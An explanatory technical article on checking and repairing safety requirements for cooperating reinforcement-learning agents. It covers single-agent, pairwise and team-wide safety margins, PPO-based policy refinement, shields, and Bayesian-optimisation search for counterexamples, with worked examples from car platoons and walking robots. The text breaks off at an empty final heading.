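# Safety specifications for one agent and for pairs of agents in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning: checking and repair

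## Background: cooperating agents, learned policies and safety requirements

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for its actions, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at the same time and pursue a common goal, such as keeping a column of vehicles moving or having a group of walking robots carry a package. A safety specification states what must not happen as they pursue it. It may concern a single agent (a speed limit), two agents (a minimum gap) or the whole team (the package must stay off the ground).

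Agents can be unsafe together even when each one meets every requirement that concerns it alone. Suppose two cars share a lane with a speed limit of 30 metres per second. The car in front drives at 20, the car behind at 25, and neither leaves the lane. Each car stays within its own limits, but the gap between them shrinks by five metres every second. If the gap was 40 metres at the start, the cars collide after eight seconds. Developers therefore need a way to check whether agents that behave safely one by one also behave safely together, and a way to change their trained behaviour if they do not.

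Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that safety requirements generally apply to a system and its surroundings together, so a test has to cover both in combination. In a system with several learned agents, each agent is part of the others' surroundings.

*Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* (Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta, 2021) introduced a method that searches for runs in which a single trained agent breaks a safety requirement, then adjusts the agent so that those runs no longer occur. *Counterexample-Guided Policy Refinement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey, 2023) extended the method to several cooperating agents.

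### States, rewards and policies

The *state* s describes the environment at one moment; for the two cars, it would contain their positions and speeds. An *action* a is what the agent does next, such as braking by a certain amount. The environment then moves to a new state s′, usually with some randomness, and yields a *reward* r. The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities of moving from s to s′ under a, the reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward k steps in the future is multiplied by γᵏ, and the agent aims to maximize the expected sum of these discounted rewards.

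A *policy* π(a|s) assigns a probability to each action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes these probabilities, and training means adjusting the network's weights. Many methods train a second network next to it, the *critic*, which estimates the value V(s): the discounted reward the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows its present policy. Write Q(s, a) for the same expectation when the agent first takes action a. The *advantage* is the difference

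A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

and it measures how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. As Amato (2024) explains in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, an algorithm can estimate it from a single step as r + γV(s′) − V(s). Say the critic rates the present state at 10, braking earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state rated 12, and γ is 0.9. The estimate is 1 + 10.8 − 10 = 1.8, so training makes braking more likely there.

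Safety enters this scheme only through the reward, and a penalty in the reward may not be enough. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta write that a well-trained policy can still fail because the environment contains uncertainty that training left out, or because the failures are too rare to lower the expected reward much. For example, a 100-point penalty for a crash that happens once in 10,000 runs lowers the average score by only 0.01 points.

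### Several agents in one game

Amato models a team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. At each step, every agent i picks an action aᵢ based on its own observations. Together, these actions form the joint action a = ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩. All agents share the same reward, which makes the game cooperative. Both the reward and the probability of the next state, T(s, a, s′), depend on the whole joint action, so no single agent controls what happens next. For example, whether the rear car can safely ease off the brake depends on what the front car does in the same step.

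Gangopadhyay and colleagues use a similar model in which the agents choose actions one after another within each cycle. Each agent has a local state, and the global state is the list of all local states. Local states may overlap, so two cars can both record the gap between them. The formal definition also gives each agent a transition function that depends only on that agent's own state and action. Read literally, this definition would not allow one robot to unbalance another through the package they carry. The paper's running text instead applies the joint action to the global state, which is the reading needed for cooperating agents.

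Their policies react only to the current local state. Amato warns that, when agents see only part of the situation, such policies can do arbitrarily worse than policies that remember earlier observations. This could affect safety. For example, a car that senses only the current gap must remember the previous reading to tell whether the gap is closing.

The information available also differs between training and use. A simulator can give the training algorithm the full state and every agent's actions, while each agent on the road has only its own sensors. The usual arrangement, centralised training for decentralised execution, exploits this difference. The critic may use all of this information during training, and the developer discards the critic afterwards because only the policies have to run.

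### PPO and its multi-agent form

Both refinement papers build on proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The algorithm collects a batch of runs with the current policy, estimates the advantage of each action taken, and uses the batch for several rounds of updates. The trouble is that the batch came from the old policy. It becomes a poor guide once the new policy behaves very differently, and a large update can wreck what the agent had learned. PPO therefore tracks the ratio

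λ = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

and maximises the average over the batch of

min(λA, clip(λ, 1−ε, 1+ε)A),

where clip replaces a ratio below 1−ε by 1−ε and a ratio above 1+ε by 1+ε.

Suppose the old policy braked in some state with probability 0.40 and the updated one brakes with probability 0.60, so the ratio λ is 1.5. Let ε be 0.2 and the advantage +2. The unclipped term is 1.5 × 2 = 3. Clipping cuts the ratio to 1.2, so the clipped term is 2.4, which is the smaller of the two and the one the objective uses. Raising the probability of braking beyond 0.48 therefore brings no gain on this sample. If braking had turned out badly, with an advantage of −2, the terms would be −3 and −2.4, and the minimum would be −3. The objective would then include the full loss, and the next update would push the probability back down. Clipping removes the incentive to move far in a direction that looks good without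 removing the incentive to undo a mistake. The ratio can still leave the interval because clipping does not impose a hard limit.

Clipping had a large effect in the original experiments. Schulman and colleagues ran variants on seven simulated robot tasks and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With clipping at ε = 0.2, the average score was 0.82. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, because on one task training left the policy much worse than random.

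The formula differs slightly in the refinement papers. Gangopadhyay and colleagues print the two clip bounds in reverse order, presumably by mistake. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta place the advantage outside the minimum, which would give −2.4 instead of −3 in the bad-braking case. This does not affect their repair step, because they fix the advantage at 1 there.

Multi-agent PPO, or MAPPO, applies the same objective to a team, averaging it over both the batch and the agents. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, tested it on four families of games and found that it roughly matched or outperformed more elaborate methods in most of them. They call the version whose critic sees global information MAPPO, and the version with a purely local critic independent PPO. The two often perform similarly. In the card game Hanabi, where players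 see everyone's cards but their own, independent PPO scored 24.00 on average with two players and MAPPO scored 23.89. With five players, independent PPO averaged 20.75 and MAPPO 23.04.

Gangopadhyay and colleagues say they use MAPPO, but they write the critic as a function of one agent's local state. This matters for pairwise safety because such a critic can account for the distance to another car only if the local state includes that distance or enough information to calculate it.

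Yu and colleagues also advise keeping ε below 0.2 for teams. In their StarCraft tests, values of 0.2 or higher often led to worse policies, while 0.05 slowed learning on several maps but gave steady, high final results. They hypothesize that each agent's environment changes as the other agents learn, and that smaller policy updates limit this change. Their advice may not apply exactly to the multi-agent refinement experiments, which use continuous actions such as forces and accelerations, because all their games had discrete actions.

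### One network for every agent

In *parameter sharing*, all agents run the same neural network, each on its own observation. It suits *homogeneous* agents, which *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020) defines as agents that can be reordered without changing the game. Such agents have the same possible actions and observations and the same reward function, and the transition function does not depend on which agent is which. Yu and colleagues shared parameters whenever the agents were of one kind and found that this made learning more efficient.

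Agents that share a network can still act differently because they usually receive different observations. But if two cars reach a crossing from mirror-image positions and receive identical observations, a deterministic network gives both the same command, so both wait or both go. The usual remedy is to add an agent identifier to each observation. Terry and colleagues prove that a single policy that reads the identifier can, in principle, reproduce any collection of separate policies, including the best one for each agent.

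Gangopadhyay and colleagues share both the policy and the critic across all agents. This is convenient, but a repair meant for the rear car also changes the weights that the front car uses.

### Searching, proving and blocking

Writers on this subject use "verifying" for three activities that support very different conclusions. For instance, Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta describe their method as "verifying and correcting" a policy, although it checks the policy by searching for failures.

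A search, which Corso and colleagues call falsification, runs the system in simulation under many conditions and looks for a run that breaks the requirement. One such run, a *counterexample*, proves that the policy violates the specification, at least in that simulator, and the developer can replay the run to see how. A search that finds no counterexample does not prove that the policy satisfies the specification. If one run in a thousand ends in a collision, there is about a 37 percent chance that a thousand random test runs will include no collisions. Further testing raises confidence, and steering the search towards dangerous conditions raises it faster, but some conditions remain untested. Searching treats the policy as a black box, so it works even for networks and simulators too complicated to analyse.

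A proof covers every case in a stated range. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. The verifier determines whether any of the infinitely many sensor readings within a given noise bound could make the network choose "forward". If none could, the proof rules out that mistake within the bound, which testing cannot do. But a check of single decisions does not show whether a series of individually acceptable decisions could end in a crash. Ruling that out requires a proof that follows the policy and environment together over time, which needs a model of the environment and far more computation. Even the single-step problem is NP-hard, so the known exact methods can take time exponential in the size of the network. Some verifiers are faster because they compute cautious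 bounds, but they may fail to certify a policy that is safe.

For teams, another open question that Marzari and colleagues list is when separate proofs about each agent are enough to show that the team is safe. For the two cars in one lane, proofs that cover only speed and lane position are not enough.

A *shield* monitors the actions that a policy proposes during operation and blocks the dangerous ones by overriding them. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes the ideal shield as one that interferes minimally, intervening only when the system would otherwise be certain to violate its specification. A shield can treat the policy as a black box, so it can be used even with a badly trained agent. The developer can then draw conclusions only about the policy and shield together, because the policy itself is no safer than before and its faults return if someone switches the shield off.

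The guarantee also depends on assumptions about the environment. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) belongs to a family of methods in which a fallback replaces any action that the shield cannot prove safe with respect to a model of the environment. If the model for the rear car assumes that the car in front never brakes harder than 6 metres per second squared, and it brakes at 8, the proof no longer applies. Gangopadhyay and colleagues argue for changing the policy itself, partly because shields take engineering expertise to build, must monitor the system constantly, and cause delays when they switch.

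## Requirements on one agent, on two agents and on the team

Before developers can search for violations of a requirement, rule them out or block them, they must write the requirement in a form that a computer can evaluate. Gangopadhyay and colleagues classify requirements by whose states they involve. A *local specification* involves the state sᵢ of one agent. A *pairwise specification*, which they call "mutual", involves the states sᵢ and sⱼ of two different agents. A *team-wide specification*, which they call "global", involves the states of all the agents or of an object they share. For each kind they use a function φ of the state, and a run fails if φ drops below zero at any step.

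| Kind | A violation occurs when | Example from Gangopadhyay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Local | φ(sᵢ) < 0 | speed of agent 1 at step 10, minus 5, is below 0 |
| Pairwise | φ(sᵢ, sⱼ) < 0, with i ≠ j | distance between two agents is below 0 |
| Team-wide | φ(s₁, …, sₙ) < 0 | angle of the carried package is below 0 |

The speed example requires a speed of at least 5, because a negative value marks a failure and the formula is negative when the agent moves slower than 5. A speed limit of 5 would need the opposite sign, 5 − speed.

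### Safety margins and how to combine them

A function of this kind is called a *safety margin*. Its value is a real number that is at least zero when the requirement holds and negative when it fails. In the earlier example of two cars in one lane, each car's local margin is the speed limit minus its speed. These margins stay at 10 and 5, while the pairwise margin, the gap between the cars, shrinks until they collide. For a package that may tilt by at most 0.25 radians in either direction, the team-wide margin is 0.25 − |angle|.

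Most real requirements have several parts. Gangopadhyay and colleagues combine the margins of two requirements A and B with three rules:

- "A and B" has the margin min(A, B), because both must hold and the worse one decides.
- "A or B" has the margin max(A, B), because one is enough.
- "not A" has the margin −A.

A requirement that must hold at every step joins the conditions for each step with "and", so the margin of a whole run is the smallest margin at any step. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) treats such requirements this way.

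The rules also cover conditional requirements, because "if A then B" means "not A, or B". Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, give the example of a drone that must stay below 3 metres whenever its battery is under 30 percent. With battery level b and height h, the margin is

max(b − 0.3, 3 − h).

At 20 percent battery and a height of 2 metres, the value is max(−0.1, 1) = 1, so the drone is safe. At 4 metres, the value is max(−0.1, −1) = −0.1, so it violates the requirement.

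Ghosh and colleagues note that margins let a tester rank failures, with lower margins indicating more dangerous failures. The drone example shows a limit of such rankings. At 50 metres with the same battery level, the margin is still −0.1, because the maximum is the value of the part closest to being satisfied, here the battery. The two parts also have different units, so a tenth of a battery charge counts as much as ten centimetres of height unless the developer rescales them.

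Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta depart from the rules in one example. A lunar lander less than 5 metres above the ground must keep its angle at or above −0.5. The margin should be max(height − 5, angle + 0.5), but their search minimises the sum of the two terms, and they treat a negative sum as a violation. At a height of 1 metre and an angle of −0.2, the lander meets the requirement and the maximum is 0.3, but the sum is −4 + 0.3 = −3.7, which wrongly indicates a violation. They say that they normalise the variables in such cases, but dividing each term by half the range of its variable still gives a negative sum, −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2. The sum misses no real violation, since both terms are then below zero, but it can send the search towards harmless runs.

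Negating a requirement by changing the sign of its margin is exact except at zero. If A has a margin of 0, so does "not A", and a test for "at least zero" would accept both. Gangopadhyay and colleagues count zero as safe, whereas Ghosh and colleagues count it as a violation. The choice rarely matters for a speed, but it can matter for contact between two bodies.

### Reading the published requirements

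The summary table in the multi-agent paper has a column of safety specifications, but some entries seem to describe failures. For the cars, Gangopadhyay and colleagues list a path error below 0.5, which is clearly a requirement. For the walking robots, they list a hull (body) angle above 0.2 and a package angle of at least 0.25. If these were requirements, a walker that stayed upright and kept the package level would violate both. The reward in PettingZoo's *Multiwalker*, a public version of the package-carrying task, encourages walkers to keep their heads horizontal, so the listed hull angle makes more sense as something to avoid.

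Reading the requirement as "above 0.2" instead of "at most 0.2" reverses which walkers the search treats as counterexamples. A walker with a hull angle of 0.1 has a margin of −0.1 under the first reading and +0.1 under the second. Anyone who reuses the table needs to decide first which meaning applies, because otherwise a program may report upright walkers as counterexamples and then train them to lean.

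Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta's single-agent paper has the same problem. It lists "angle > 0.2" as a safety criterion for a pole that the agent is supposed to keep upright. For the lunar lander near the ground, it lists "angle > −1 or angle < 1", which is true of every number, so the margin, max(angle + 1, 1 − angle), never falls below 1. They presumably meant "and". The margin would then be 1 − |angle|, which becomes negative when the lander tilts too far.

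The pairwise requirement for the walkers, "distance ≥ 0", needs a different correction. Ordinary distance is never negative, so no run could violate the requirement. A run could violate it if "distance" meant signed distance, which is positive when two bodies are separate, zero when they just touch and negative when they overlap. *A Differentiable Signed Distance Representation for Continuous Collision Avoidance* (2023) builds signed distance from the shortest shift that would bring two separate bodies into contact and the *penetration depth*, which is the shortest shift that would separate two overlapping bodies. For example, two round robots, each with a radius of 0.5 metres, have a signed distance of 0.3 metres when their centres are 1.3 metres apart and −0.2 metres when their centres are 0.8 metres apart.

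If the requirement is a signed gap "≥ 0", two walkers that touch still satisfy it. *Control Barrier Functions via Minkowski Operations for Safe Navigation among Polytopic Sets* (2025) rules out contact by requiring a signed distance strictly above zero. A developer can also avoid the issue by requiring a positive minimum distance. Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) do this for aircraft in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*. They require every two aircraft to stay at least r_safety apart, and set r_safety to 0.5 metres for small drones. The margin, distance − 0.5, turns negative well before the drones' centres meet, so ordinary unsigned distance is enough.

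The team-wide requirement for the cars is that if every pair of cars has a distance above zero, the platoon's speed must be above zero. This forbids the cars from stopping without cause, but a collision does not violate it, because once two cars overlap, the "if" part is false and the whole statement is true. For example, if the signed gap is −0.5 and the crashed cars are stationary, the margin is max(0.5, 0) = 0.5, which counts as safe. The crash violates only the separate pairwise requirement, so a developer who tested the team-wide formula alone would miss it.

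### How many requirements, and how large

One local rule for each of n agents gives n requirements. One rule for each pair gives n(n − 1)/2, because each agent has n − 1 partners and each pair is counted once. Ten agents have 10 speed limits but 45 minimum gaps, and a hundred agents have 4,950 minimum gaps. "No two agents collide" refers to the whole team, but it is equivalent to applying the rule to every pair, and its margin is that of the closest pair. A requirement on the angle of a shared package cannot be split into requirements on pairs.

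The geometry can reduce the number of pairs to check. Ten cars in a single lane form 45 pairs, but it is enough to check the nine gaps between neighbours, because if those are all positive, cars further apart cannot be touching either. This does not work for drones that can approach each other from any direction.

Each pairwise requirement also involves more variables than a local one. In the model that Choi and colleagues use for air taxis, one aircraft has four variables: two position coordinates, a heading and a speed. Two aircraft have eight, but the distance between them does not depend on where the pair is on the map or which way the map is turned, so five are enough: two for relative position, one for relative heading and one for each aircraft's speed.

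One extra variable can greatly increase the computation needed by methods that divide the state space into a grid. With 50 values per variable, the grid has 6.25 million cells for one air taxi and 312.5 million for a pair. If all the aircraft are alike, the developer can analyse one pair and reuse the result for the other 44. A requirement that depends on the full state of ten air taxis involves 40 variables, and a grid of the same fineness would have about 10⁶⁸ cells.

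### Why a pairwise requirement does not split into local ones

It would be convenient to replace each pairwise requirement with one local requirement per agent, since a developer could then check every agent separately. A very small example shows why this generally fails. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the combination (1, 1) is unsafe. The agents could be two cars at a crossing, with 0 for waiting and 1 for going. The safe combinations are

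(0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0).

A local requirement lists the values that one agent may choose. Two local requirements joined by "and", one for each agent, cannot reproduce the pairwise requirement. To allow the safe combinations (1, 0) and (0, 1), both lists must contain 1, but then they also allow (1, 1), which is unsafe.

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) uses the same set of safe states to compare two ways of deriving a local list. The standard *projection* keeps a value for one agent if it is safe with at least one choice by the other agent. Both agents keep 0 and 1, so the collision remains possible. The *restricted projection* keeps a value only if it is safe with every choice by the other agent. This leaves only (0, 0), which is safe but excludes the other two safe combinations, so neither car ever goes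 at the crossing.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) adds a reward to the example. If (1, 0) gives the team the highest reward, the cautious lists rule out the best safe choice. A contract in which agent 2 commits to choosing 0 makes that choice available again.

A developer can express the pairwise requirement with local conditions joined by "or", as "agent 1 chooses 0 or agent 2 chooses 0", but not with local conditions joined by "and". The developer cannot check conditions joined by "or" separately for each agent. A developer who tests agent 1 alone and sees it choose 1 cannot tell whether the run violates the requirement, because that depends on what agent 2 did at that moment.

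### When local limits are enough

Some requirements do split, such as "agent 1 chooses 0 and agent 2 chooses 0" when both cars must wait, which is already two local requirements. More generally, Brorholt and colleagues state that their two projections agree if the safety of a state depends only on the variables that the projection keeps. Agent 2's value then cannot make a safe choice by agent 1 unsafe.

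Local limits can also guarantee a pairwise requirement without being equivalent to it. Let robots A and B move along a corridor 10 metres long, with A on the left, and require a distance of at least 2 metres between their centres. The developer confines A to positions up to 4 metres and B to positions from 6 metres onwards. The local margins are 4 − x_A and x_B − 6, and they add up to the pairwise margin:

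(4 − x_A) + (x_B − 6) = x_B − x_A − 2.

If both local margins are at least zero, so is their sum, and the robots keep their distance. The robots can also keep their distance when one local margin is negative. With A at 5 metres and B at 8, they are 3 metres apart and the pairwise margin is 1. But A has left its zone, so its local margin is −1 and a local check would report a violation even though the pair is safe.

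The zones are restrictive because they must work for every position of the other robot. On a plot of A's position against B's, the safe combinations form a triangle with an area of 8 × 8 / 2 = 32. The zones allow a square with an area of 4 × 4 = 16, so they forbid half of the safe combinations. No other pair of zones allows more than half. With n robots in a row, the best zones allow a fraction n!/nⁿ of the safe combinations, which is 22 percent for three robots and less than 0.04 percent for ten. The loss is harmless if each robot has all its work inside its own zone, but a robot that must deliver something to the far end of the corridor cannot do its job.

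This kind of caution can leave no usable solution. Adalat and colleagues tested six cooperative tasks, and three of them, at the chosen safety specifications, had no shield made of independent limits for each agent. In one of these, Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through to the goal. The runner must always be able to get back out until the team reaches the goal. Limits that hold whatever the teammates do must account for a teammate stepping off its plate, so they keep the runner out of the doorways. A safe plan exists, but it relies on the other two agents staying on their plates.

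### What a requirement mentions and what causes its violation

A specification is local, pairwise or team-wide depending on whose states its formula mentions, regardless of which agent can cause a violation. For example, a walker's hull angle is a local quantity because it describes how far that walker leans. But the walkers carry one package between them, so if a teammate stumbles, the package can tip and push the walker past its lean limit, even if the walker's own actions would have kept it upright with a steady load.

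A local failure can also affect the whole team. Gangopadhyay and colleagues point out that when one of the walkers carrying the package falls, the package may fall too. Such a run violates both a local and a team-wide specification. For repair, they assign each run to only one specification, so the assignment does not identify every requirement that was violated or the agent whose failure led to the others.

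A third agent can break a pairwise requirement too. Brorholt and colleagues model a column of cars in which any two cars that collide stop and can no longer be controlled. If the rear car hits the middle one, the middle car cannot move away when the front car reverses towards it, which the model permits. The gap between the middle and front cars then closes because of the rear car's mistake, although the requirement for this gap applies only to the other two cars.

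According to PettingZoo, each walker in Multiwalker observes its own hull angle and, with some noise, the relative positions of its neighbours and the angle of the package. A walker could therefore estimate pairwise and team-wide margins from its own observation. The pairwise and team-wide requirements are still not local, because the walker's teammates also affect the gap between neighbours and the package.

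Brorholt and colleagues offer a precise test for influence between agents. Let π be the policies of the whole team, and let π′ be the same policies except that agent j has a different one. Write ρᵢ for a sequence of agent i's own observations and actions. Agent i *depends* on agent j if, for some choice of π, π′ and ρᵢ,

Pr(ρᵢ | π) ≠ Pr(ρᵢ | π′).

In the walker example, a developer could keep walker 1's policy fixed, replace walker 2's policy and compare how often walker 1 leans at each angle. A clear difference shows that walker 1's lean depends on walker 2's policy, but this may not be dangerous, since walker 1 might stay within its limit in both cases. Finding no difference in a few comparisons does not prove independence, because another policy for walker 2 might change how walker 1 leans.

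If walker 1 depends on walker 2, a successful test of walker 1's hull angle applies to the team tested, but may not apply after walker 2 changes. With parameter sharing, every update can change walker 2 as well, so the developer has to retest even the local requirements with the whole team present.

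## Searching for counterexamples

Both refinement papers look for counterexamples by running the trained policy in a simulator from many starts. Simulations take time, and a well-trained policy may fail from only a small share of starts, so it helps to use earlier results to choose later tests. *Bayesian optimisation* does this by fitting a statistical model to the margins measured so far and using the model to pick the next start.

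### The search loop

The developer first lists the quantities that could vary, which can include the physics as well as the starting state, and sets bounds on each. For a cart that balances a pole, Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta vary the four starting values of the state between −0.05 and 0.05. They also vary a mass, the length of the pole and the force of each push. For a column of three cars, Gangopadhyay and colleagues vary the position of the middle car between 0 and 5, the position of the rear car between 0 and 3, and the velocity between −1 and 1.

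Let p stand for one choice of all these values. The search repeats the following steps:

1. Choose a p within the bounds.
2. Run the policy from p until the run ends, and record the states and actions.
3. Compute the margin of each requirement at every step and keep the lowest value, f(p).
4. If a requirement fails, store the run as a counterexample.
5. Update the statistical model with p and the measured margins.
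6. Remove the explored failure region from the search space.

The loop stops when no unexplored region remains or the budget runs out. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta allow 200 runs per iteration of testing and repair.

Step 6 is needed because ordinary Bayesian optimisation converges on a single minimum, so it tends to return one failure or many near-copies of it. The pseudocode in the 2021 paper removes only the tested point p, but the accompanying text describes removing an area. Removing only p would achieve little with continuous values, since the next test could start a millimetre away. The size of the removed area affects how many counterexamples the search reports, so the count is not a failure rate.

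### Predicting the margin of an untested start

The statistical model is a *Gaussian process*. For each untested start p\*, it gives a predicted margin m and a variance σ² that expresses how uncertain the prediction is. Both depend on a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two starts are. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta use

k(p, q) = exp(−|p − q|²),

which is 1 for identical starts and close to 0 for distant ones. They assume a mean of zero before any tests, which gives

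m(p\*) = k\*ᵀ K⁻¹ f

σ²(p\*) = k(p\*, p\*) − k\*ᵀ K⁻¹ k\*.

Here f lists the measured margins, K holds the kernel value for each pair of tested starts, and k\* holds the kernel values between p\* and each tested start.

Suppose the only run so far started at p = 0 and had a margin of 2. At p\* = 1 the kernel value is 0.37, so the predicted margin is 0.37 × 2 = 0.74 and the variance is 1 − 0.37² = 0.86. At p\* = 3 the kernel value is about 0.0001, so the predicted margin is almost 0 and the variance almost 1, as if there had been no run.

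This kernel treats a difference of 1 the same way in every variable. The masses in the cart experiment differ by at most 0.1, which gives a kernel value of at least 0.99, so the model would treat all masses as nearly the same. The forces range from 8 to 12, and the model would treat the two extremes as almost unrelated. A developer therefore needs to rescale the variables or fit a separate length scale to each.

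The formulas also reproduce every measured margin exactly, which is right only if the same start always leads to the same run. A policy that samples its actions can produce different margins from the same start, so Ghosh and colleagues add a noise variance to the diagonal of K.

To choose the next start, Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta use *expected improvement*. If f_min is the lowest margin so far, the expected improvement at p is

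EI(p) = E[max(0, f_min − f(p))].

For a Gaussian prediction this equals

(f_min − m) G(z) + σ g(z), with z = (f_min − m)/σ,

where G and g are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. Let the lowest margin so far be 0.6. Start A has a predicted margin of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and start B has 0.8 with a standard deviation of 1. The expected improvements are 0.11 for A and 0.31 for B. The search tests B, although its predicted margin is higher, because the true value could be far lower.

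Expected improvement favors starts that are likely to give a lower margin than any run so far, so a developer who wants many different failures has to correct for that. After a run with a margin of −2, a start with a predicted margin of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has an expected improvement very close to zero, even though it would almost certainly produce another counterexample. Removing the region around the worst failure helps only if the search also stops measuring improvement against −2.

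### One run with three vehicles

For example, three cars, each 4 metres long, drive in one lane. The local requirement is a path error below 0.5 metres, and the pairwise requirement is a positive gap between every two cars. The search picks a starting state with 6 metres between the front and middle cars and 4 metres between the middle and rear cars. The front car slows down, the middle car brakes hard to avoid it, and the rear car reacts too late to avoid hitting the middle car.

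| Time (seconds) | Gap front–middle (metres) | Gap middle–rear (metres) | Gap front–rear (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.5 | 5.5 |
| Lowest | 1 | −0.5 | 5.5 |

The largest path errors are 0.1 metres for the front car, 0.3 for the middle car and 0.2 for the rear car, so the local margins are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. The pairwise margins are 1, −0.5 and 5.5. The pairwise search stores this run as a counterexample because of the gap between the middle and rear cars, whereas a search limited to local requirements would count it as safe.

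One simulation yields all six margins. More pairs thus mean more modelling, but the developer does not need a separate run for each pair.

### Why each margin has its own model

Both refinement papers fit a separate Gaussian process to each predicate, meaning each basic condition in a specification. One reason not to fit a single Gaussian process to the minimum of the developer's six margins is that this minimum has kinks. Suppose that moving the middle car forward by d metres leaves a starting gap of 6 − d in front of it and 2 + d behind it. Each gap changes smoothly with d, but the smaller of the two rises until d = 2, where both are 4 metres, and then abruptly starts to fall because the closest pair has changed. The kernel above assumes smooth functions, so it fits each gap well but fits their minimum badly.

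Ghosh and colleagues measured the effect on a small test problem, which was to find the minimum of

max(sin w + 0.65, cos w + 0.65)

for w between 0 and 10. The value is negative on only about 1.6 percent of this interval. They repeated the search 15 times with different initial samples. With separate models for the sine and the cosine, it settled on the minimum after about 5 iterations every time. With one model for the maximum it needed more than 35, and in 5 of the 15 repetitions it did not get there within 50. On a task where a car has to climb out of a valley, a single model found fewer counterexamples than random sampling for one of the two controllers they tested. A badly fitting model can therefore be worse than none.

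The other reason is that the margins can differ in scale. Peltomäki and Porres (2022), in *Falsification of Multiple Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Online Generative Adversarial Networks*, point out that one margin can mask another if the search sees only the minimum. If the run above had ended after two seconds, the smallest of the six margins would have been 0.2, from the middle car's path error. The minimum would have been the same whether the closest cars were 10 metres apart or 1 metre apart, so it would not have shown that a collision was near.

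A search with separate models needs a rule for choosing one next start. Peltomäki and Porres describe an earlier algorithm, minBO, which finds the start with the highest expected improvement under each model and runs the best of these. This suits requirements joined by "and", where a single negative margin is a violation. When requirements are joined by "or", every margin must be negative for a violation. Ghosh and colleagues handle both cases by computing a pessimistic estimate for each margin, combining the estimates with the same minimum and maximum rules as the margins, and testing the start with the lowest result.

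minBO has a model for each margin and updates all of them after every run. This can take a lot of computation, since ten agents have 45 pairwise margins. Peltomäki and Porres use neural networks instead of Gaussian processes and, after a warm-up period, train only one network per step, favouring the one for the requirement that seems easiest to violate.

### Searching over one agent or two

A pairwise search has to vary the starting states of both agents because their combination matters. Gangopadhyay and colleagues vary each walking robot's hull angle and two velocity components, which makes six values for two walkers. With ten settings per value, one walker has a thousand possible starts and two have a million. Even a search for local violations should vary both walkers' starting states, because the walkers share a package and can influence each other through it. Three values would be enough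 only if the other walker had no influence.

The bounds are also a problem for pairs, because the developer sets an interval for each variable, and two starting states that are each harmless can make failure unavoidable when combined. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 8.3 metres to stop, so every policy crashes if the car starts 5 metres behind a stationary one. A search for low margins tends to find such cases. The same can happen with one agent, since the published bounds for the hull angle run from 0 to 2π and so include a walker that starts upside down. Gangopadhyay and colleagues flag starts that already violate a requirement as irrecoverable, but this check would miss the car example, which begins with a positive gap.

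Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, filter out such cases with a second, independently trained policy, counting a crash only if that policy completes the task from the same start. The filter also discards genuine faults that both policies share.

Parameter sharing can reduce the computation a pairwise search needs. If two drones run the same network and the environment treats them alike, exchanging their starting states only swaps the labels in the run. The search can then skip half of the starts, or five of every six orderings with three drones. All pairs can also share one model of the gap between drones. The gap between drones 1 and 2 from the starts (a, b, c) behaves like the gap between drones 1 and 3 from the starts (a, c, b), so each run gives that model three data points instead of one.

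This shortcut does not work for three cars in a column, because the bounds fix which car drives in front and the middle car has a neighbour on each side. Agent identifiers in the observations also break the symmetry, as does a fixed order of moves if later agents respond to what earlier ones have just done.

### Margins that jump

Separate models remove the kinks between pairs, but the margin of a single pair can still be irregular. It is a minimum over time, so it has a kink wherever the moment of closest approach shifts from one part of the run to another. It can also jump. For example, if two cars at a crossing let whoever arrives first go ahead, starting one car ten centimetres further back may flip the order and turn a smallest gap of 3 metres into a collision. The cart with the pole has only two actions, pushing left and pushing right, so a tiny change in the state can reverse a push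 and alter the rest of the run.

Both refinement papers list the smoothness assumption as a limitation of their method. When the assumption is wrong, the search can still find failures, and any counterexample it finds is real in the simulator. The risk is that it misses others. If a narrow strip of starts that lead to failure lies between two safe tests, the model may predict a comfortable margin across the strip with little uncertainty, so the search may not test there.

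### What an empty search shows

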